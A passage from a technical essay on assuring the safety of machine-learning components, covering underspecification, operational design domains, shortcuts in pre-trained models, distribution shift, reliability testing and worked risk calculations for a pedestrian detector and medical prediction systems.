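When the data contain a shortcut of the kind Zech and colleagues studied, the best-scoring model has to use the wrong feature, because that feature improves the score on held-out data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a different problem. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can return many models that score about equally well on held-out data. Some of these models may work in use and others fail, and nothing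 in the procedure favors the ones that work.

A standard model of an epidemic shows how the same data can fit very different forecasts. It has two unknowns, the transmission rate *β* and the average duration of infection *D*. Early in an outbreak almost everyone is still susceptible, and the number of infected people grows at the rate *β* − 1/*D*, so early data determine only that difference. Both *β* = 0.3 per day with *D* = 10 days and *β* = 0.7 per day with *D* = 2 days give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But the first pair predicts a peak at which about 30 per cent of the population is infected at once, and the second predicts about 4.5 per cent. The forecast depends on the values from which the fitting procedure starts its search.

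Neural networks have millions of unknowns rather than two. To test them, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets random choices in training such as the starting weights. They confirmed that the models scored alike on ordinary test data, then compared them on stress tests, which check behaviour that the ordinary test does not.

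In one experiment, researchers trained 50 networks of a standard design on ImageNet. They also adapted a larger network, already trained on a much bigger collection of images, to ImageNet 30 times. The stress tests were distorted versions of the ImageNet test photographs and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between models in brackets.

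| Test | Standard network | Larger, pre-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The standard networks varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A network's rank on the ordinary test poorly predicted its rank on the distorted images. Two standard networks gave different answers for 16 per cent of the ordinary photographs and 51 per cent of those in ObjectNet.

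The researchers found the same effect in a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten versions and tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. The AUC varied more between versions on the new camera than on the standard test set. Two versions gave almost equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar types of camera, but their reliability clearly differed for the fifth. The evidence was weaker for a system that classifies skin conditions. Its accuracy varied between versions within some skin types, but chance could explain most of this.

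The effect also occurs without a deep network. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 simple additive models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants occur together, so a model can use one or another with almost no change in its score. A model's performance on British participants was only weakly related to its performance on others, with a rank correlation of 0.135.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found a larger effect in speech recognition. They adapted a pre-trained speech model six times to 460 hours of audiobook recordings from the LibriSpeech collection. All six runs started from the same weights, so the seed could affect only things like the order of the recordings. On new LibriSpeech recordings, the share of words the models got wrong differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a different collection,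 it differed by up to 8.57 points, and the model that did best on LibriSpeech did worst.

The seed also changed how accurate the models were for particular groups. For Black speakers in a third collection, the six models' error rates spanned 4.68 points. The usual margin of error, which researchers calculate from a single trained model, was 1.76 points wide.

Adding more varied recordings, for a total of 960 hours, reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. The study covers one model family and only English speech, and its six runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

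In a safety case, test results therefore apply only to the set of weights that was tested. If the braking team adds wheelchair users to its data and retrains, the new detector may match the old one's overall score but miss pedestrians that the old one found. The team would have to repeat its stress tests after every retraining.

Retraining can also help the team diagnose a failure. If every version fails on pedestrians away from the stripes, the data probably reward the wrong rule, and the team has to change the data. If only some versions fail, the data don't determine which rule the model learns, and the team can select a version that passes. But the test covers only the conditions someone thought to include. In the language experiments of D'Amour and colleagues, a model's results on one stress test were usually a poor predictor of its results on another.

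### Interrogating the model

Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that developers who rely too heavily on a human-defined ODD when testing a learned component will gain false confidence and miss safety problems. They first describe how engineers use such definitions for ordinary equipment. If a machine must work between −20 and 40 °C, engineers choose parts that work in that range, and a thermometer shows when the temperature is outside it. A human operator also understands the limits much as the designers do.

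A learned component has no understanding of rain, roads or lighting. It receives arrays of numbers, and the boundary between those it handles well and those it doesn't may not match any distinction people would draw in such terms. Ryan and McDermid give the example of street art on a building, which a widely used detector labelled as a bus. They also cite the Tempe collision, but it supports their case less well because the developers had failed to consider jaywalking pedestrians in their design. In their view, refining the operational design domain, testing more edge cases and adding data will at best close a few more gaps, possibly at a cost out of proportion to the benefit.

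They propose that developers keep the human-defined ODD for designing the component, then "interrogate" the trained model to find the domain in which it actually works. Developers would compare the two domains, describe the gaps in terms that safety engineers can use, and look for ways to make each gap safe elsewhere in the system. They would retrain the model only if a gap posed a severe risk and had no better remedy. They would base monitoring on the model's actual limits, since the conditions that are hard for people, such as fog, may differ from those that are hard for the model.

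The paper is a two-page position statement and reports no experiment. Ryan and McDermid write that they are "unsure how feasible" the approach would be. They expect that translating a model's internal workings into facts about the real world will be difficult. They also recognise that the model's domain may change substantially with each retraining, as the experiments with random seeds would suggest.

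The X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues tests saliency maps, a popular way to interrogate a model. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to the model's output. If it highlights the corner of the picture instead of the chest, a doctor might suspect that the model used a shortcut. The researchers measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and checked whether this measurement helped separate correct reports of disease from false ones.

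The maps' concentration on the chest hardly helped to identify false reports. For the convolutional network, the maps for false reports at NIH were about as concentrated on the chest as those for correct ones. In Hanoi, the correct reports had more concentrated maps, so a warning rule fitted at NIH made detection worse there. Adding the maps to a measure of the model's confidence never raised the AUC for detecting errors by more than about 0.01. Confidence alone was a more useful guide, though a modest one. Keeping only the more confident half of the convolutional network's reports in Hanoi reduced the share of false ones from 56.6 to 42.1 per cent.

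This evidence concerns individual errors and one way of summarising the maps, whereas Ryan and McDermid want a description of the whole domain. Zech and colleagues had some success with this, since their maps highlighted the metal token. But they already suspected that the hospital mattered and had trained a network to recognise it. They had to examine images themselves to discover that the emergency department's X-rays were stored with light and dark reversed.

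A more basic reply to Ryan and McDermid is that only the human-defined domain specifies what the system must handle. Studying the detector's weights cannot establish that a car must stop for a wheelchair user. Even the model scope depends on human judgement, because it consists of the inputs on which the outputs are *acceptable*, and people decide what is acceptable. Geirhos and colleagues similarly observe, in discussing stars and moons, that the intended solution is in the eye of the beholder. If developers let the model's domain replace the ODD, every failure would fall outside the domain by definition, and the system would appear to have no faults.

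Ryan and McDermid do not go that far, since their procedure begins with the human-defined ODD. The reply therefore does not answer their main criticism, that a description of what the system must do is poor evidence of what the model can do. Developers need to describe both, because the hazard comes from conditions in the ODD that the model cannot handle. For each such condition, they must improve the model, add another safeguard or stop the system from operating there. They do not have to act on inputs that the model handles outside the ODD.

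### Large pre-trained models

Many developers now start from a model that someone else has *pre-trained* on a very large and varied dataset, then adapt it to their task or use it as it is. If the dataset includes nearly every kind of street, patient or machine, few situations will be new to the model. The distinction between problem space and data space could then seem obsolete, and a careful list of conditions might be unnecessary.

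Some evidence supports part of this claim. In experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, the pre-trained network was twice as accurate as the standard one on ObjectNet and more than five times as accurate on blurred images. It was also larger, so pre-training may not explain all of the improvement. Kömen and colleagues compared 20 models pre-trained on images of human tissue. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), they found that models with more training data tended to be less sensitive to differences between hospitals, with a correlation of 0.69, but none was fully robust. The accuracy of D'Amour and colleagues' pre-trained network also still varied with the seed, by 1.9 points on images with altered contrast, compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones.

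Pre-training can build the same shortcuts into a model before a developer adapts it. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong and colleagues (2025) examined ten models that turn each tissue image into a list of numbers called features, from which developers build a classifier. The features predicted which hospital had prepared the tissue more accurately than they predicted the type of cancer. Classifiers built on these features made mistakes because images resembled those of another class from the same hospital.

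Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) show in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* how strong the effect can be, and that developers can reduce it. They used an algorithm to group lymph node images from five Dutch hospitals by the features of a model called Phikon-v2. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the grouping matched the images' hospitals at 0.46 and the presence of cancer at 0.00. Images from three hospitals that used the same scanner fell into one group.

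After further training to make the model less sensitive to scanners and stains, the figures were 0.01 for the hospital and 0.67 for cancer, although none of the five hospitals had contributed to that training. Across ten models, the average robustness score rose from 0.72 to 0.87. The researchers work for Waiv, which released two of the improved models. Their method addresses a problem that others had already identified and does not search for unknown shortcuts.

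Finding shortcuts in a pre-trained model can be difficult even when researchers know what to look for. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) studied MedCLIP, a model trained on several X-ray collections and medical text. They attached 17 small classifiers at different depths of its image network. The AUC for detecting a collapsed lung was 0.840 in patients with chest drains and 0.812 in those without. An earlier network trained only on NIH images had scored 0.940 and 0.770, so MedCLIP seems to depend less on drains.

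The labels make that comparison uncertain. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images and found a drain in three that were labelled "no drain". In another collection, the results for different scanners suggested that the model was using a shortcut, but images from one type of scanner also had a letter "R" in the corner. The analysis could not show whether the model responded to the scanner or to the letter, which is the problem of translation that Ryan and McDermid anticipated.

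General-purpose models that accept both text and images have a still broader training set. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), from Microsoft Research, put six of them, including GPT-5, through stress tests based on medical examinations. The models often chose the right answer even after the researchers removed the image a question was about, and small changes in wording could reverse their answers. A high score on such a test is therefore poor evidence that a model can read X-rays, because it can get much of that score in other ways, though the results do not prove that the models cannot read them. These 2025 models now have successors, but the study warns that newer models may be just as brittle despite higher scores.

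*ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven leading systems on 32 unusual cases from clinical practice, and physicians graded the answers. The systems tended to stop at the first abnormality in an image, and their wrong answers were fluent and expressed no uncertainty. The cases are few and deliberately difficult, so the results cannot show how often such errors occur in ordinary practice. One author works for FutrBridge, which is inviting AI companies to test their models on the unpublished cases.

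These tests all come from medicine, and a car or robot built on a pre-trained model would need its own. But the results count against the general claim, because models with broad training still depended on which hospital the data came from and how questions were worded. Geirhos and colleagues had already argued that shortcuts do not disappear when a dataset grows, because large datasets also contain systematic patterns.

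Broad pre-training data is also harder to inspect than the braking team's own 200,000 frames, because developers of large models often do not disclose it. Without that data, the team cannot make the checks that Ashmore and colleagues recommend for coverage, accuracy and planted entries, or say which inputs are out of distribution. It also may not know whether its test is fair, because the training data may have included photographs from a public test set. If a model answers a question about a missing image, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the question was in its training data or the model guessed well from the text.

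The team can still test the model as a black box on crossings it has filmed since the model's release, which cannot have been in the training data. But if one pedestrian in a thousand uses a wheelchair, 299 random crossings, enough to support a claim that the miss rate is below 1 per cent, have only about a one-in-four chance of including a wheelchair user. If the training data were documented, the team could look for conditions with few examples and test those first. Without documentation, it has to stage tests for each important condition and combination, and it needs the written ODD to identify them.

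## How a mismatch changes the risk estimate

A detector that often misses wheelchair users can still have an excellent test score if the test set contains none. To work out how far that score is from the error rate on the road, developers need to know how often each situation occurs in use and how often the model fails in it.

Let *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) be the loss, a number for how bad it is that the model *f* gives the output *f*(*x*) when the correct output is *y*. In the simplest version, zero-one loss, every error counts as 1 and every correct output as 0. Let *P* be the training distribution and *Q* the operating distribution (Dietterich's formula for weighting simulated tests used the two letters the other way round). The expected losses are

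*R*(*P*) = Σ *P*(*x*, *y*) *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*)

*R*(*Q*) = Σ *Q*(*x*, *y*) *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*)

where each sum runs over all possible inputs and correct outputs. With zero-one loss, *R*(*P*) is the error rate on inputs like the training data and *R*(*Q*) is the error rate in use. Test records drawn from *P* give an estimate of *R*(*P*), but the danger to road users depends on *R*(*Q*).

In statistics, risk means expected loss. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, argue that making a system safe means reducing epistemic uncertainty as well as risk. They use "risk" for cases where the outcome is unknown but its probabilities are known, and "epistemic uncertainty" for cases where the probabilities are unknown or only partly known. A developer who has data from *P* and must make a claim about *Q* usually faces epistemic uncertainty.

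### One missing condition

Suppose that one in a thousand of the pedestrians the car meets uses a wheelchair, and that the data contain no wheelchair users. The detector misses 0.3 of them and 0.0001 of everyone else. The test set suggests an error rate of 0.0001. The rate in use is

*R*(*Q*) = 0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.3 ≈ 0.0004

Three quarters of the errors come from the missing condition. Suppose a missed wheelchair user suffers ten times as much harm on average as any other missed pedestrian, because other pedestrians can often jump clear. The last column of the table gives harm in units of the average harm from missing a pedestrian who doesn't use a wheelchair.

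| Pedestrians | Share of use | Error rate | Errors per million encounters | Harm per million encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the data | 99.9% | 0.0001 | 100 | 100 |
| Missing from the data | 0.1% | 0.3 | 300 | 3,000 |
| All | 100% | 0.0004 | 400 | 3,100 |

The expected harm is 31 times the estimate from the test set, and 97 per cent of it falls on the group that the developers never tested. Training with zero-one loss would not account for this difference. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that such losses measure the distance between an output and a label, whereas the human harm from an error can depend on the situation.

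Relying on the test score also misdirects effort. Halving the error rate on familiar pedestrians halves the measured error rate but removes only an eighth of the errors in use. Halving the error rate for wheelchair users would remove three eighths of the errors in use, but the test score would not change.

### What the guarantees of learning theory cover

For a fixed model and *n* independent test records from *P*, a result known as Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured error rate is more than *ε* away from *R*(*P*). That chance is at most

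2*e*^(−2*nε*²)

The inequality holds whichever distribution supplied the records, but it applies only to that distribution. Like the earlier bounds, it becomes a guarantee about use if *P* = *Q*. According to the National Academies, assuming a single, unchanging distribution has produced elegant theory that breaks down when the distribution changes.

More data from *P* does not correct this error. With ten million test frames, the estimate of 0.0001 would be within about 6 per cent of the true rate under *P*, but it would still be only a quarter of the true rate in use.

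*R*(*P*) and *R*(*Q*) can be equal by luck, for example if the detector happens to recognise wheelchair users, who are absent from the data, as well as it recognises everyone else. But the records contain no evidence of whether it does. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that where there are no samples, the model's output depends entirely on its inductive bias, the assumptions built into the type of function the developers chose.

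A complication remains even when *P* = *Q*, because expected loss is a long-run average and each user experiences only a few of the outcomes. At an error rate of 0.0004, a car that meets 2,500 pedestrians will fail to detect one on average, but it has an 8 per cent chance of failing to detect three or more.

### Reweighting the test results

Developers who know how *Q* differs from *P* can sometimes correct for it. Suppose that the correct output for each input is the same under both distributions, and only the input frequencies *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) differ. If *ℓ*(*x*) is the expected loss on input *x*, then

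*R*(*Q*) = Σ *q*(*x*) *ℓ*(*x*) = Σ *p*(*x*) × [*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)] × *ℓ*(*x*)

The last expression is an average over *P*, so developers can estimate it from their existing test records by multiplying the loss on each record by *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) and averaging the results.

The weights for day and night crossings in the earlier example are ratios of this kind. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) describes two hypothetical testers who ignore such ratios when testing the same cat-and-dog classifier. One reports an accuracy of 94 per cent and the other 86 per cent, because nine-tenths of the first tester's pictures show cats and nine-tenths of the second's show dogs. On random German photographs, the accuracy would be 90.7 per cent.

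The formula fails where *p*(*x*) is zero and *q*(*x*) is not, because the weight requires division by zero. No test record has such an input, so the sum omits its contribution. In the wheelchair example, every record shows a familiar pedestrian and has a weight of 0.999. The weighted estimate is 0.0000999, slightly lower than the uncorrected one and still a quarter of the true rate.

The average weight over many records from *P* should equal the share of *Q* that the records cover, here 0.999 instead of 1. A developer who knows *q* exactly could infer from the shortfall that the records miss part of *Q*. Rescaling the weights to average 1, a common step, removes this shortfall.

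Weighting is also unreliable where *p*(*x*) is small. If 10 of 100,000 test records show wheelchair users, each has a weight of about 10. The detector would miss three of the ten on average, but it has a 3 per cent chance of missing none, and each miss adds 0.0001 to the estimate, as much as all the errors on familiar cases combined. Unequal weights also affect training. According to *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019), the guarantee for a classifier trained with such weights depends on the Rényi divergence between the two distributions, and it weakens as the weights become more unequal and the divergence grows.

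### A bound that allows for a mismatch

Reweighting assumes that *P* and *Q* overlap and that the correct answers agree. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove bounds that need neither assumption. The simplest bound on *R*(*Q*) is the sum of *R*(*P*), twice the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to any set of inputs, and the average disagreement between the correct answers in the two domains. In the wheelchair example, the distributions differ by at most 0.001 and the correct answers agree, so the bound is 0.0001 + 0.002 = 0.0021. This is valid, though about five times the true rate. However, nobody can accurately measure the difference between two arbitrary distributions from a finite sample.

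Their main theorem therefore considers only differences that could matter to the type of classifier in use. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, every classifier in the chosen class satisfies

*R*(*Q*) ≤ *R*(*P*) + ½*D* + 4√[(2*d* ln 2*m* + ln(2/*δ*)) / *m*] + *λ*

- *R*(*P*) is the classifier's error rate under the training distribution. Developers estimate it from ordinary labelled test records.
- *D* is the divergence between two sets of *m* unlabelled inputs, one from *P* and one from *Q*. For any two classifiers in the class, one can count how often they disagree on each set. *D* is twice the largest gap between those two rates of disagreement.
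- The square root allows for the chance that the samples are unrepresentative. It shrinks as *m* grows and increases with *d*, the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class is.
- *λ* is the lowest total that any single classifier in the class could achieve if one added its error rate under *P* to its error rate under *Q*.

The proof compares the trained classifier with a reference classifier, the one that achieves *λ*. Under *Q*, the trained classifier's error rate is at most the reference classifier's error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. Their disagreement rate under *Q* exceeds that under *P* by at most half the true divergence. Under *P*, their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these bounds gives every term except the square root, which accounts for estimating the divergence from samples.

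Developers can cheaply collect unlabelled pictures from the road, so they can estimate a divergence before anyone annotates them. Ben-David and colleagues suggest training a classifier to predict which distribution a picture came from. The more accurate the classifier is, the further apart the distributions are. Finding the best classifier is usually intractable, so in practice the estimate is approximate.

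*λ* cannot be estimated from unlabelled data alone, because it includes an error rate under *Q*, and counting errors requires correct labels for data from use. Suppose that cars in one city must stop for anyone waiting at a crossing, cars in another need not, and such scenes make up 2 per cent of the pictures from each city. Every classifier is wrong about these scenes in one city or the other, so *λ* is at least 0.02. Yet the divergence may be near zero, because the pictures from the two cities may look identical. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) concludes that making the two sets of inputs more alike can be insufficient when no classifier does well on both.

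Ben-David and colleagues expect *λ* to be small in the applications that interest them, such as a spam filter for a new user who broadly agrees with earlier users about what counts as spam. A safety engineer would need labelled data from operational use to support that assumption.

The theorem also requires too many pictures to certify an error rate as low as 0.0004. Even for a very simple class with *d* = 10, the square-root term is about 0.2 at 95 per cent confidence with 100,000 unlabelled pictures from each distribution. Reducing it to 0.0001 would take nearly a trillion pictures. The theorem is still useful for showing which differences between *P* and *Q* matter.

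### How much a failure-free test can show

One could avoid the problem by testing the finished system in real use. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli ask why software should have a failure probability, since it doesn't wear out. They answer that a program responds to each input either correctly or incorrectly, and its failures appear random because its inputs arrive at random. A failure probability therefore describes a program together with a distribution of inputs.

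If each of *n* independent trials fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest *p* that is reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true failure probability were higher than that, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials would be less than 5 per cent. This is why 299 successful crossings earlier supported a miss rate below 1 per cent.

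For a target of one failure in a billion hours, the rule requires 3 billion failure-free hours. A single car running day and night would need about 342,000 years, and a fleet of 10,000 would need 34 years. Butler and Finelli use a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. They calculate that 10,000 copies of a system that just meets this target would take 114 years on average to produce one failure.

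Repairing faults found during the test does not shorten it enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to an experiment in which engineers had removed six faults from a program one at a time. The trend implied that the engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years. The problem is worse for a learned model, because retraining can change its behaviour on inputs that it used to handle.

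The rule also requires the trials to be independent draws from *Q* with a constant failure probability. Trials drawn from *P* support a claim about *P* only. In the wheelchair example, 10,000 trials from *P* have a 37 per cent chance of producing no failures. The developers would then claim a failure rate below 0.0003, when the true rate in use is 0.0004. With 10,000 trials from *Q*, the chance of seeing no failures is only 2 per cent.

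If the limit is one failure in a billion hours, the match with *Q* must be extremely close. A single condition that occurs in one hour out of ten million, and in which the system fails 1 per cent of the time, is enough to reach that limit. The test fleet would have to encounter that condition about as often as real users do, and somebody would have to notice each failure.

These results do not rule out measuring reliability in general. Butler and Finelli show that testers could reach the same target in 16 days for a system that handles one input a month, if each test took a tenth of a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Many components also have far less demanding targets, because other parts of the system help prevent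 harm.

### Writing down the operating distribution

All these calculations need *Q*, which an ordinary ODD does not include. The table for the braking system lists light snow but not how often it falls, which could be one day in ten or one in a thousand. The method of Christensen and colleagues for deriving an ODD from records also leaves out frequencies by design. Software reliability engineers use the term *operational profile* for a list of the demands on a system with the frequency of each. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) argues that an ODD for autonomous vehicles needs such probabilities as well as a list of scenarios.

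The same paper cites an evaluation in which the language model GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on one reading test and 55.2 per cent on another. A user would see about 87 per cent accuracy if nine-tenths of their work resembled the easier test, and about 59 per cent if nine-tenths resembled the harder one. The mixes in the evaluation were also illustrative, since nobody had measured what users do.

Wiesbrock proposes a way to build the profile into the ODD. His example is a train that must detect obstacles on the track. Engineers first describe the domain as an ontology, a structured list of the things that can occur, with their properties and relations. They then divide each property into ranges, such as calm, weak, moderate and strong for wind. Every situation belongs to exactly one combination of ranges, and the engineers assign each combination a probability. Wiesbrock calls the result a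 probabilistically extended ontology, or PEON.

A realistic domain has too many combinations of properties for anyone to enter the probability of each by hand. The engineers therefore specify only how often each range occurs overall, and describe the dependencies between properties as functions with a few parameters. An algorithm then calculates the probability of each combination. Testers draw their cases at random from this model, so common situations appear more often than rare ones.

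The model also determines how many cases to run. Suppose the highest acceptable failure rate is 0.001 and the developers expect their system to fail at half that rate. If they accept a 5 per cent chance of wrongly failing the system and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly passing it, Wiesbrock's formula gives about 31,500 cases. The rule for failure-free tests would require only 3,000, but a system with the expected failure rate would have a 22 per cent chance of passing them all.

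An accurate *Q* can still give a misleading average. In one of Wiesbrock's examples, a detector is allowed to miss at most one person in 10⁸. It misses light-skinned people at a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ and dark-skinned people at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸. If the two groups are equally common, the average roughly meets the requirement, even though the rate for dark-skinned people is twice the limit. The PEON lets testers restrict the distribution to each group and apply the requirement to each one separately.

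A PEON is a model of *Q* and may be wrong. If the engineers assume that one pedestrian in ten thousand uses a wheelchair, instead of one in a thousand, the predicted error rate falls from 0.0004 to 0.00013, even if they have measured the detector's performance on wheelchair users perfectly. A property left out of the ontology has no probability at all. Wiesbrock wants engineers to keep subdividing the domain until the failure rate is the same throughout each class, but admits that they can hardly do this systematically. He argues that a rough model is better than none, and reports that in his earlier experiments even rough models did much better than combinatorial test selection. That is plausible for an accuracy of 90 per cent, but a rough model of rare conditions would be of little use for a target of one failure in a billion hours. The PEON does at least make the assumed frequencies explicit,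 so a customer or auditor can dispute them.

One way to handle doubtful frequencies is to calculate with ranges. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) divides the possible demands into *K* groups and estimates their probabilities from a usage log without committing to a single prior belief. In its statistical model, if *m* of *M* logged demands fall into a group, the estimated probability lies between *m*/(*M* + *s*) and (*m* + *s*)/(*M* + *s*), where *s* sets the weight of prior opinion. With *s* = 2 and a log of 1,000 pedestrians, none in a wheelchair, the upper limit for wheelchair users is about 0.002. If the error rate for this group is 0.3, it could contribute as much as 0.0006 to the overall rate. The range allows for wheelchair users even though the log contains none, but only because someone defined the group in advance.

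The error rate within each group is a separate problem. *CUBICS* (2026) describes a method that estimates a failure rate for each situation and combines the rates into an overall guarantee. Its controlled test simulated 5,000 operating cycles, with eight combinations of rain, wind and time of day. A situation that made up 0.1 per cent of use would occur about five times in that many cycles, too few to measure its failure rate. Engineers can measure that rate by testing the rare situation deliberately, then use the profile to weight it in the overall estimate.

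The National Academies propose that developers train a component to keep risk below the tolerable level for every distribution in a stated range. If wheelchair users might make up 0.01 to 1 per cent of pedestrians, the highest error rate across that range is about 0.0031, and the system would have to be acceptable at that rate. The National Academies warn that a model built to be safe across the range may be extremely conservative and perform poorly.

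### From model errors to hazards

A risk estimate still has to relate the error rate to harm. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a requirement on a neural network from a safety target. Its example is an aircraft system that detects No Entry signs during taxiing and alerts the crew when the aircraft approaches one. Pilots also look for the signs, so the system is an additional layer of protection, and the safety assessment classes the loss of an alert as minor.

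The assessment allows the component to miss a sign with a probability of at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. The network examines 12 images during each approach, and the component reports a sign if the network finds it in at least six of them. The component therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If each image has the same independent probability *μ* of a miss, the probability of failure is

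Σ C(12, *i*) *μ*ⁱ (1 − *μ*)¹²⁻ⁱ, for *i* from 7 to 12

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images from 12. The result equals the target when *μ* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses one image in ten can thus be part of a component that fails once in 20,000 approaches.

A short proof makes the link to learning theory by showing that, for a yes-or-no classifier with zero-one loss, the expected loss equals the probability of failure on a random input. Engineers can then enter that probability in a fault tree, a diagram that combines the failure probabilities of components. Aviation practice had used such probabilities only for hardware. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate that engineers could check whether the measured miss rate is close enough to the true one with 26,393 independent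 samples, provided that the samples come from a representative distribution. He therefore treats a careful description of the input distribution as part of defining the ODD.

Successive images of the same sign are not independent, as Pai acknowledges. Suppose that the network misses 50 per cent of images when the sun is low and 5.6 per cent otherwise, and that the sun is low on a tenth of approaches. The average is 10 per cent, so the network meets the requirement. But the component fails on 39 per cent of low-sun approaches, or nearly 4 per cent of all approaches, which is almost 200 times the target. Pai replies that the method assumes independence only to set the requirements, and that developers must verify the component on realistic sequences. In that case, the per-image test is not enough by itself. Testing whole approaches would take about 15,000 independent ones without a failure,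 which is demanding but possible. The method also leaves out false alarms for now, and Pai accepts that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

The same miss can be harmless or fatal in the car, depending on the controller and the distance. At 50 km/h the car needs about 16 metres to stop. If the camera films 30 frames a second and a pedestrian comes into view at 30 metres, the detector can miss almost 30 frames in a row and the car will still stop in time. If the pedestrian steps out at 17 metres, it can miss only one. A better estimate of danger than the error rate is therefore

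Σ *q*(*s*) × P(error in *s*) × P(hazard, given an error in *s*)

where *s* runs over the situations in the operating domain. The last factor depends on the brakes, the controller, any backup system and the people involved. In Tempe, the changes of classification were so dangerous because the software discarded an object's track each time.

Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, show that even this sum is incomplete, because an accurate output can also create a hazard. In one of their examples, a lane-keeping system correctly measures the distance to an old lane marking that road workers have replaced, so the car steers out of its lane. In another, a drone has learned to avoid collisions by banking left, which often works. But if it meets an aircraft head-on at short range, the rules of the air require both to bank right, and a left turn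 takes the drone into the other aircraft's path. If the labels record the distance to the nearest visible marking, a zero-one loss counts the lane measurement as correct, and the hazard would not appear in *R*(*Q*) even if the developers knew *Q* exactly.

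## New sites, changing conditions and detection during operation

When developers take a system to a new hospital or city, or leave it running while conditions change, the operating distribution *Q* moves away from the training distribution *P*. Probability theory offers two ways to write either distribution as a product:

*P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x*) × *P*(*y* | *x*) = *P*(*y*) × *P*(*x* | *y*)

The bar means "given". The kind of change depends on which factor differs in *Q*.

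If only *P*(*x*) differs, the inputs have changed but the correct answer for each input has not. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a pedestrian detector trained on summer pictures that must then detect people in winter clothes. Fog and a noisy camera sensor also change the inputs. The survey treats objects of an unknown class separately. If a dog crosses the road and the training labels include no dogs, the model cannot give a correct answer.

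The frequency of outcomes, *P*(*y*), can change too. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs and is often fatal. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports sepsis in 7.1 per cent of hospital encounters at one US health system and 2.2 per cent at another. Suppose that at both health systems a warning system catches 60 per cent of cases and wrongly flags 12 per cent of other patients. Then 28 per cent of its warnings are correct at the first and only 10 per cent at the second. Developers who know the new frequency can correct the predicted risks by multiplying each patient's odds by the ratio of the new overall odds to the old. Here the ratio is about 0.29, which turns a risk of 28 per cent into one of 10 per cent.

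A change in *P*(*y* | *x*) means the same input now calls for a different answer. If worn tyres limit deceleration to 5 m/s², the car needs about 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h instead of 16. With a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, the car could previously wait a little before braking, but now it should already be braking. As with the two cities with different crossing rules, the change cannot be detected from unlabelled pictures.

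These changes often arrive together. Winter brings thick coats, fewer people on foot and less grip.

### Changes caused by the system itself

A system that influences what people do also changes the records that developers later use to check or retrain it. Suppose that 100 patients would develop sepsis without a warning, and the system flags 60 of them in time. If doctors treat those 60 early and prevent sepsis in 30, the records show 70 cases, of which the system flagged 30. Its sensitivity, the share of cases it catches, appears to be 43 per cent instead of 60. The 30 warnings that prevented sepsis look like false alarms, and a model retrained on these records would learn that such patients are at low risk, much as the pneumonia models did for patients with asthma.

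Warnings can also make the system appear to catch a larger share of cases than it does. Under the definition Wong and colleagues used, a patient has sepsis if organ damage occurs around the time when doctors order a culture (a laboratory test for microbes) and start antibiotics. A warning may prompt doctors to do both for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, and the patient then counts as a case the system predicted. If this happens to 20 patients and treatment prevents no cases, the system appears to have caught 80 of 120 cases, or 67 per cent, instead of 60 of 100.

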